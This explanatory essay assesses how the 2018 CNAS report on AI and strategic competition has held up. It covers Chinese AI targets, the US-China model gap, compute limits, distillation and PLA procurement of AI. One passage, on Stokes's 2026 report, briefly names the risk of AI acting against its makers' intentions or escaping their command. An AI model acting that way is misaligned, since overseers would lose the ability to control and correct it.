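# The 2018 CNAS report "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" and how its forecasts have held up

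## What the report is and how it argues

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the distribution of economic and military power among states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, published it on 25 July 2018. At the time, China had had a national AI plan for a year and the United States had no structured strategy. The authors, Michael Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Gregory Allen and Paul Scharre, reason from past industrial revolutions and list what they take to be the sources of national power in AI. They then examine China, India and Russia, and end with eleven recommendations to the US government.

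### The authors and the series

In 2018 Horowitz was a political science professor who had written a book on how military innovations spread between countries. Scharre directed CNAS's programme on technology and national security and had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Kania, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, studied Chinese defence innovation. Allen also held an adjunct post there.

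Two of the four later went into government to work on the subject. CNAS (2019) announced Allen's move to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where Allen became director of strategy and policy. In 2022 Allen joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and wrote there about export controls on advanced chips to China. Horowitz's CV, posted by the University of Pennsylvania (2024), lists a term as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from April 2022 to August 2024. While in that post, Horowitz wrote the US government's declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to The Penn Gazette's *Rules of Engagement*. Scharre is now CNAS's executive vice president. Kania has since earned a Harvard doctorate and holds a 2026 research fellowship at West Point, according to her CNAS profile. Part of what happened after 2018 is therefore the authors' own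 work, which matters when judging their advice.

The report completed a series of three. Scharre and Horowitz wrote the first, an introduction to the technology for policymakers. The second, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), came out on 10 July and covers particular uses, such as finding software flaws, spreading propaganda, tracing illicit money and jamming radio signals. The third covers the combined effect of such uses on competition between states. It refers to safety concerns "outlined in a previous section", but no earlier section outlines them, which suggests that the authors cut the three reports from one longer text.

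### Forecasts, targets and warnings

The report makes few definite claims. The phrase "remains to be seen" occurs four times in the country studies alone. Any comparison with later events therefore has to start by identifying what kind of statement is being tested.

Some sentences in the report are forecasts of what will happen or probably will, such as the statement that China "likely will remain at the forefront of advances in AI". Others pass on a government's goal without predicting that it will be met. For example, the report gives Beijing's aim of an AI industry worth 1 trillion renminbi, about $150 billion, by 2030. If China misses that target, the error is Beijing's. The report also warns about what could follow if the United States fails to act, for example that falling behind in AI "would present a risk for U.S. global economic and military leadership". Such a warning is hard to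 refute because it can't be tested if the United States stays ahead.

### The argument from industrial revolutions

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* starts by arguing that AI is "more akin to electricity or the combustion engine" than to a particular weapon. Economists call this a general-purpose technology, one that changes many parts of an economy. Horowitz (2018) had worked out the comparison two months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. AI can steer a vehicle, sort information or help a commander plan, and one method can serve very different purposes. For example, the image recognition that tags holiday photographs also picks out objects in drone video for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme.

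"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" then describes how earlier industrial revolutions affected the balance of power. The First Industrial Revolution made Britain the leading power in Europe. The Second, in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, had no single winner. Britain, Germany, France, Russia, Japan and the United States competed for coal and oil and built up chemical and car industries, and the report presents that rivalry as part of the background to the First World War. It is more cautious about the Third, the wave of microprocessors and electronics that began in the late 1970s, and notes that experts dispute whether it was a revolution at all. Still, it argues that this wave helped the United States pull further ahead. Each revolution changed the balance of power differently, so the arrival of a powerful technology does not by itself determine who gains.

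An inventor keeps a first-mover advantage only until rivals can copy the invention. France invented exploding shells, but Britain then adopted them faster and used them better. The report contrasts this with stealth aircraft, which radar struggles to detect. They came out of the "Second Offset", an American effort to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces with better technology. Stealth was a discrete technology with purely military uses, so foreign companies had no commercial reason to develop it, and the United States kept its lead for a generation.

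Horowitz argues more generally in his article that technologies spread slowly when each unit is expensive and only armed forces want them, and quickly when there is money to be made from them. The report applies this rule to AI. Image recognition has obvious civilian uses, so military versions of it should spread fast. Battle-management software has few, so a country that develops it may keep it to itself for longer.

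The other factor was whether organisations changed how they worked. The report's example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it with HMS Furious, but it also had the world's best battleships and valued carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier was a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Within a generation, carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships.

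Horowitz adds a detail the report omits, which is that carrier warfare remained difficult even after everyone could see its value. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed. If reorganisation is also the hard part of adopting AI, a rival could obtain the same software and still not catch up, and a good adopter's lead might outlast the inventor's.

### Half hardware, half software

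"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" considers how easily others can copy AI. Software usually spreads more easily than hardware, because companies have reasons to sell it and many countries that make few weapons have skilled programmers, but the report calls it "far too simple" to treat AI as merely software.

The report divides the life of an AI system into two phases, training and use. During training, the system learns from data. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and works best on specialised chips. Better chips can cut training time from days or weeks to hours or minutes, which lets developers try more ideas, and they also reduce electricity costs. Some systems cannot be built without very large computing resources. The trained system is a piece of software that may need orders of magnitude less hardware to run than it took to create. In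 2018, researchers commonly put trained models online for anyone to download.

The barrier is therefore mainly to creating advanced AI. How it spreads after that depends on whether its creators publish, sell or keep their models. On this account, a handful of rich countries could gain a first-mover advantage and dominate the making of advanced AI, even as its use spreads rapidly to many others. In his article, Horowitz describes this dominance more bluntly, writing that AI "could help the rich get richer" if others cannot afford the compute.

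The report's account is weak on the compute needed to use AI. Running one copy of a model takes little compute compared with training it, but running millions of copies across an economy or an army takes a lot. Compute can therefore limit the use of AI as well as its invention. The report addresses this only in its discussion of the custom chips inside phones and drones.

### Six elements of national power

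The combustion engine made secure access to oil an element of national power, and the authors ask what will play that part for AI. They admit that "it is hard to know at this point", and offer six possibilities:

- Data: large quantities of the right type. Oil is much the same wherever it comes from once refined, but data is not. A country that wants to find objects in satellite images gains nothing from a store of mobile phone records.
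- Talent: enough people who can build and apply AI, whether a country trains them or attracts them from abroad. New PhDs could then command $300,000 to $500,000 a year, or more.
- Compute: the machines for training. Those with less can use systems that others have trained, but those with more will build the original ones.
- Organisations able to adopt AI: companies and agencies with people who can use it, a strategy for doing so, and training.
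- Public-private cooperation: a government's access to innovation in private companies, which lead the field. The authors gave China a "significant edge" here because of military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian and military technology development.
- Willingness to act: how far a country's rules allow AI to be used. Strict privacy law on health data protects citizens but may rule out helpful applications, and the authors leave the net effect on national power open.

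The report does not weight the elements on its list. It later suggests that human capital may prove decisive, and elsewhere calls data the fuel of AI, but it never compares the two. The list does make clear that building AI is only part of what matters. Data, talent and compute help a country create AI systems, whereas the remaining elements largely determine whether it uses them, including systems built by others.

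### How well the history holds up

The report's historical argument is uneven. It credits Britain with an early industrial lead that took the rest of the world decades to match, but elsewhere it states that in the 19th century "it was difficult to generate sustainable technological advantages". Both can be true if the first statement is about a whole economy and the second about single inventions. A rival could copy a shell or a standard railway gauge fairly quickly, but would need longer to develop the engineers and firms that put machines into one trade after another. The report does not draw this distinction, and attributes Britain's lead to its being "the first mover", an explanation that the other passage weakens.

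The report's military example from the same period is mistaken. The report says the First Industrial Revolution "enabled Napoleon's levée en masse", the mass mobilisation that gave countries with large populations an advantage over small professional armies. Revolutionary France had little factory industry when it decreed the levée in August 1793, six years before Napoleon took power. The change came from a political revolution. A footnote in Horowitz's own May 2018 article lists the levée as a military innovation that scholars do not tie to technology. The mistake does limited damage to the larger argument, since an army that transforms itself without new machines is good evidence that organisation matters. The report also dates the first Soviet crewed spaceflight to 1958, but Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961.

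Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has since offered a theory that accounts for the British case better in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding asks which country spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest, whereas most scholars of the subject had asked which country dominated the leading industries of its day. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the book and includes Ding's reply.

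A new technology does little for productivity until large numbers of ordinary engineers can fit it to particular trades. Ding calls the schools and training systems that widen this pool of engineers "skill infrastructure". In countries that have them, productivity eventually rises across the economy, often decades after the invention, and economic power shifts as a result. Britain succeeded in the First Industrial Revolution because its associations supported many mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the Second Industrial Revolution, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

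The reviewers accept much of this but raise some serious objections. Daniel Drezner argues that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that a lag of decades is longer than any politician will plan for. David Kang doubts the Japanese case because Japan had far fewer people than the United States and so was never likely to catch up, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to do so. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy did reach 71% of the American one in the early 1990s, against about 65% for China's now. Those figures show that the Japanese challenge was real, but not that slow diffusion ended it. Kang's alternative explanation, that Japan stopped reforming, remains plausible.

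"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" already contained a less developed version of Ding's central idea. The report says that countries rarely gain sustainable advantages in "raw technology categories", and that market forces may produce inventions that government then fails to use. It leaves open whether creating AI first or working out first how to use it will matter more, but suggests that history favours use.

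According to the report, no country dominated the Second Industrial Revolution, whereas Ding sees the United States overtaking Britain. The report's discussion of adoption is also mostly about armed forces and government agencies, while Ding's is about ordinary firms, so a country could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Ding's book concluded that, by his standard, the United States was better placed than China to build the skills that AI requires.

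### Narrow AI and the wider question

The report considers only narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, such as recognising objects in images. Horowitz explained in the May article that narrow applications seemed the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, and that experts disagreed about whether far more general systems were a few years or hundreds of years away. The restriction was outdated within five years, by which time single models could write prose and computer code and interpret pictures. This weakens the reasoning about data in particular, because the contrast between satellite images and phone records depends on using a separate system for each task, while a general model learns from a mixture of sources.

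Horowitz later helped edit *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume on more general systems with papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. CNAS returned to the question in August 2026 with Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when or whether it will arrive, and asks what would follow for the United States and China.

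Stokes agrees with the 2018 report on the main point, that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. AGI could shift power through faster economic growth, control over the flow of information, new military capabilities and downstream political effects, among other routes. Stokes adds large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI acts against its makers' intentions or escapes their command. The 2018 report has no real counterpart to this risk, though it does warn of accidents if countries rush unsafe systems into use.

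Stokes also considers fewer countries, concentrating on two powers, whereas the 2018 report expected competition in AI to be "much more multipolar" than the space race, with room for countries such as Israel and Singapore. Stokes follows the two powers through four phases: both pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and finally both have it. The old question of first-mover advantage is most acute in the third phase. But AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case neither government could be certain which phase it was in.

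## China's AI industry: the forecasts and the record

The study of China is the longest of the three country studies in the 2018 report. Most of it builds on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the Chinese government released in July 2017. CNAS linked the plan to a shock in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chinese leaders saw this defeat and American policy papers from later that year as signs that the United States was pulling ahead. By November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology had opened an office to carry out the plan, with more than 15 bodies involved. Cities and provinces followed with their own plans.

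### The trillion-yuan target

The plan called for China's "core" AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It set separate, much larger targets for related industries, rising to 10 trillion yuan by 2030. CNAS repeated the 1 trillion figure without the word "core", so a reader could take it to cover everything connected with AI.

China reached the target five years early, by the government's count. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the plan's target for that year. However, the announcement does not define "core" or make clear whether the figure is revenue.

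Under any definition, the makers of leading AI models account for little of the total. Z.ai, a Beijing laboratory with some of China's best models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. That is less than a thousandth of the minister's figure. China has met the target, but by a definition that its government controls, and the total is poor evidence of how advanced Chinese AI is.

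Li also reported that more than 30% of manufacturers with an annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. If Ding is right that countries gain from a technology by spreading it through ordinary firms, this figure matters more than the size of the AI industry. But it is imprecise, because "adopted" could mean anything from a single trial to a redesigned factory.

### The national team and the companies that now lead

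The Chinese government assigned each company in a "national team" one field in which to build shared AI platforms. Baidu had autonomous vehicles, Alibaba's cloud business had smart cities, Tencent had medical imaging and iFlytek had voice technology. CNAS described this arrangement and forecast that the major technology companies "will remain integral players".

By September 2026 most of the leading companies were different. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the most important in China. Of these companies, only Alibaba was on the national team. The other three were founded after CNAS published its report, Z.ai by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019 and DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023.

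The team reflected the narrow AI of its day. The government had not assigned anyone to build a general language model, which can be useful in several of these fields at once. Baidu did well in its own field, though. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up 175% on the year before, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

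The forecast about the major companies was right about Alibaba and defensible for Baidu, but it did not allow for newcomers. CNAS was more accurate in observing that private companies had pioneered Chinese AI before the state took an interest. Private companies led again with language models, although public money still played a part, since Z.ai originated in a state university.

### How far Chinese models are behind

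CNAS's one broad forecast about Chinese AI was that the country would probably stay "at the forefront". It did not define the term, and the available measures of the gap between Chinese and American models differ widely.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index. By this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, about the same as o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from April of that year.

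CAISI (2026) reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 and placed about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In this statistical model, the difference between ability and difficulty determines an AI model's chance of success on a task.

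DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore roughly twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5).

What this means in practice depends on the task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving it, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. A 10% chance becomes 58%. But if DeepSeek's model already succeeds 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than three percentage points. The same difference in ability can therefore look large on a hard test and almost disappear on an easy one, as some of CAISI's results show:

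| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 46% |
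| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |

Scores on public tests may also be inflated, because the questions may have appeared in the model's training data or the developer may have tuned the model to that style of question. The two software tests suggest this is happening, since the models are seven points apart on the public test and 34 points apart on CAISI's private one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking puzzles are also public and show the widest gap.

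On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, and outsiders cannot check a secret test. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI's average gap is similar to CAISI's estimate, which also makes eight months more believable than two.

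Stanford HAI, by contrast, concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". It bases this on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 1,464.

Stanford HAI expresses this difference as 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many of the questions people ask are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so votes measure everyday usefulness better than performance on the hardest tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some companies adapt their models to Arena.

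Rankings, by contrast, can exaggerate a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July 2026, but ninth by mid-September, ABC News reported. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, and a single company can take several places. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers joint British and American tests of hacking skills alone, placed Kimi K3 well below the leading American models but above Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

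The most recent official estimate of overall ability shows a somewhat shorter lag for China than the estimate for DeepSeek did. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking skills the lag was about four months. Two results are too few to establish that the gap is closing. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if American models are improving faster than before.

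The forecast came true in the sense that matters most for the balance of power. Chinese laboratories are months behind the American leaders and ahead of those in other countries. In Stanford HAI's comparison of leading developers, the only company from a third country, France's Mistral, had 1,416 points, below Alibaba and DeepSeek. The words "likely" and "at the forefront" were loose enough that China could have done noticeably better or worse without proving CNAS wrong. China has not yet met the plan's more ambitious aim of becoming the world's premier centre of AI innovation by 2030.

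### The data advantage

In 2018 many people expected data to be China's great strength in AI. The reasoning, as CNAS summarized it, was that machine learning needs large datasets and a state that controls its internet can collect them "in a much more systematic way than the United States". CNAS also noted that American companies such as Google held enormous amounts of data too.

CNAS remarked that phone records are no use for reading satellite images, which undermines the idea of a general data advantage, because a country can then be ahead only in data for a particular purpose. State control of the internet might help with censorship or tracking people but do nothing for a system that designs drugs. CNAS made the two points in different sections and did not connect them.

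Scharre returned to the subject in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about how countries compete over AI in data, compute, talent and institutions. He rejects the argument that China's large population gives it an advantage in data. He argues that a company's access to data depends on how many users it can reach, and that the big American platforms collect data from people all over the world, while most Chinese platforms have comparatively few users abroad.

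Language models have further weakened the 2018 argument for a Chinese data advantage. They are first trained on very large collections of text, much of it from the open internet, which developers in California can gather as easily as those in Beijing. The training material that Chinese laboratories have since found hard to get is the output of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That dependence is hard to reconcile with a broad Chinese data advantage. Of the report's claims about China's AI industry, this one has held up worst, though the report itself raised the main objection to it.

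### Compute, and copying without permission

The Chinese laboratories fell somewhere between CNAS's two groups, those that build advanced AI and those that use what others have built. They trained their own models with far less compute than the leading American laboratories and came close to matching their performance.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. That is a fifth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, yet Kimi scored 145 on the index and GPT-4 scored 126. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, came out four months before Kimi and scored two points higher. It may have taken over 100 times as much compute as Kimi, although Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Large amounts of compute can apparently produce a lead, but others can then reach the same level with much less.

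Better training methods explain part of this. Another part may be distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Competitors can therefore copy some of a model's ability even if its owner only sells access and keeps the parameters on its own computers. CNAS's account of how trained systems spread left out this route.

Companies disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). It attributed more than 23 million of these exchanges to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot had denied in July that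 distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, and told Chinese media that original improvements in the model's architecture were responsible.

Both could be partly right. A laboratory can distil on a large scale and also design a better architecture, and counting exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them. Anthropic is also a competitor. The better evidence is what happened when distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Someone familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had started to distil Google's and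 Meta's models instead. Both sources are unnamed, and Moonshot did not comment. If their accounts are accurate, distillation mattered more than Moonshot's July denial suggests.

Chips are the other constraint. American export controls kept the best ones out of China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence when such a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

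Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, or one major model every six months. Without any access to compute abroad, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, 陳 reports, and compute inside China cannot make up the shortfall. Moonshot is therefore renting more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips, but one of Reuters's sources says the new rule could still delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

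The chip shortage is also affecting established companies. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba's cloud business rents computing power to other companies, so its chip shortage probably limits both the development and the use of AI.

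Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that this could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind competitors, only a little more than the gap CAISI measured for DeepSeek in the spring. That is less dramatic than the very gloomy view in The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. A nine-month gap would still leave China in second place. It would also support CNAS's view of compute as a source of advantage, though the advantage would be a lead of months that the leader has to keep renewing.

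CNAS's other claim, that trained models spread easily, has come true. The leading American companies now keep their best models closed, but Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. According to Li, the Chinese minister, China ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source models over the past year.

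Such a model is free to download but costs money to run. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 and B200 data-centre chips, so the spread of the largest models still depends on access to hardware. Even so, price is part of their appeal, since V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. American restrictions on Chinese laboratories therefore affect people outside China, because if Z.ai and Moonshot release their next models late, everyone who relies on free models will have to wait too.

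## Military AI in China, and the other countries the report examined

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can also use the free Chinese models that companies abroad download. Such models did not exist when CNAS described the PLA's plans for AI in 2018, but the PLA's intended uses for AI have changed little.

### What the PLA wanted from AI

According to CNAS, AlphaGo's victory in 2016 helped prompt China's military AI plans as well as its civilian ones, because it made Chinese commanders worry that AI could disrupt command and decision-making. The PLA calls the next stage of its modernisation "intelligentization", the use of AI in weapons, planning and command. It builds on "informatization", the use of networks and data. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted that AI would lead to "a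 profound military revolution".

The PLA hoped AI would let it leapfrog the United States and gain a decisive advantage over its regional rivals. CNAS listed the uses under development: autonomous unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, war games and training, information warfare, and support for commanders' decisions.

The revolution was Liu's forecast, and the leapfrog was the PLA's aim. "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" itself said only that China was advancing in research on these uses, which "might enhance its future capabilities". That would be true of almost any army that bought software, so it is more useful to ask whether the report listed the right uses and how far the PLA has got with them.

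### What the PLA is buying

The list was right. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, describes Chinese investment during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns, and says the PLA is "almost certainly" adding AI to its war games.

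The PLA has been slower to work out how to fight with these tools. According to the Department of Defense, it is still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. Its main operational concept, which PLA writers began to discuss in 2021, is to link sensors and forces in one network and use AI to quickly find weak points in the American military. But the PLA issues doctrine in whole generations, which is poorly suited to AI because the best models change every few months. The 1999 generation lasted until 2020, and PLA leaders complain that they can't update doctrine as they learn.

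Purchasing records show what the PLA is trying out. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect American naval forces, predict unrest from news and social media, recognise people by their walk, or make deepfakes.

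Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None of the requests was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to be testing many ideas cheaply and expecting some to fail. The records do not show which ideas worked or whether any unit adopted them, and they exclude secret purchases.

The largest change since 2018 is that one commercial language model can now do many of these jobs. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system based on DeepSeek that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for a model to use in "psychological attack".

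IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises further examples that two US House committees published in November 2026. In May the PLA sought to run DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax on an internal network with no internet connection, to help develop software and AI agents. It also wanted DeepSeek for a range where personnel practise cyber operations, and the required functions included "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

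The Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes university-affiliated teams that use DeepSeek models to combine intercepted signals, agents' reports and other intelligence into assessments for commanders. According to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), Chinese researchers have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

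These records weaken CNAS's argument that battle-management software would spread slowly because it has few civilian uses. In January 2026 the PLA asked for servers to develop a command system with Qwen and DeepSeek, general models built for civilian customers. The model at the centre of such a system is free to download, but the PLA still has to supply the military data and the links to sensors and weapons, so part of the system remains hard to copy.

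Some PLA units want American chips as well, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that security concerns prevent the PLA from relying on them. In May 2025 one PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which are subject to US export controls, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The requests don't show how many chips the units obtained.

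### Doubts inside China

Chinese specialists have been less confident than Liu. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these specialists feared that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. Sam Bresnick, who wrote the study, told Lawfare that Chinese experts worry the gap may be widening but hope to leapfrog the United States in the longer run.

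CSET's *Key Takeaways China’s Military AI Roadblocks* lists the experts' doubts about whether the PLA can build trustworthy AI and keep its communications working in an intense war. The experts also criticised the PLA's data handling, high-end sensors and testing standards.

Researchers who want funding have a reason to emphasise a gap, and most of these articles predate ChatGPT. However, the official press has admitted similar problems. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper. Their writers expected large gains from AI but acknowledged that systems could malfunction, learn from biased data or be manipulated by an enemy.

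China's 2018 hope of leapfrogging the American military therefore remains distant. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers for the research organisation RAND. They report that the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century.

PLA Daily also insists that people will stay in charge. An article from New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI should be "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that this promise may no longer hold. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want AI advice partly because it does not trust its officers' decisions, yet those same officers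 are supposed to notice when the AI is wrong.

### What only a war would show

The PLA has not fought in decades, and has never fought with its current equipment and organisation. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes war games and predictive models as the PLA's substitute for combat experience. But simulations depend on their assumptions, and without recent combat the PLA has little to check those assumptions against.

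Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study based partly on interviews with military operators from the United States and Asian countries, argue that equipment does not translate directly into effectiveness. They expect the PLA to have trouble hitting targets it has not planned for and getting its services to fight together. AI is meant to help with both, but several of the causes they identify are organisational, and software will not remove them. The PLA's dual command, in which a political commissar serves alongside each military commander, could slow decisions in battle. Purges have removed many operational commanders. Corruption may also have left the PLA with falsified training and evaluation records, and an AI system trained on them would learn from false information.

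Jones and colleagues set out to examine weaknesses, so their work is not a balanced estimate of Chinese strength. Still, their findings support the argument, drawn from the history of aircraft carriers, that armed forces benefit from a new technology only if they reorganise around it. Nobody can tell for certain from the PLA's purchases and exercises whether it has done so. Only a war would show whether its commanders would trust an AI system under fire, or how well the system would work while an enemy jammed its communications and fed it false data.

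### Has military-civil fusion given China an edge?

CNAS judged that military-civil fusion gave China a "significant edge" in 2018, which implied that the PLA would find it easier than the Pentagon to use what private companies invent.

Chinese leaders have tried to bring the military and civilian sectors together since 1978. Xi Jinping made this fusion a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of its main commission in 2017. According to the Department of Defense, the policy now uses conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks to help the PLA put private-sector advances into military systems.

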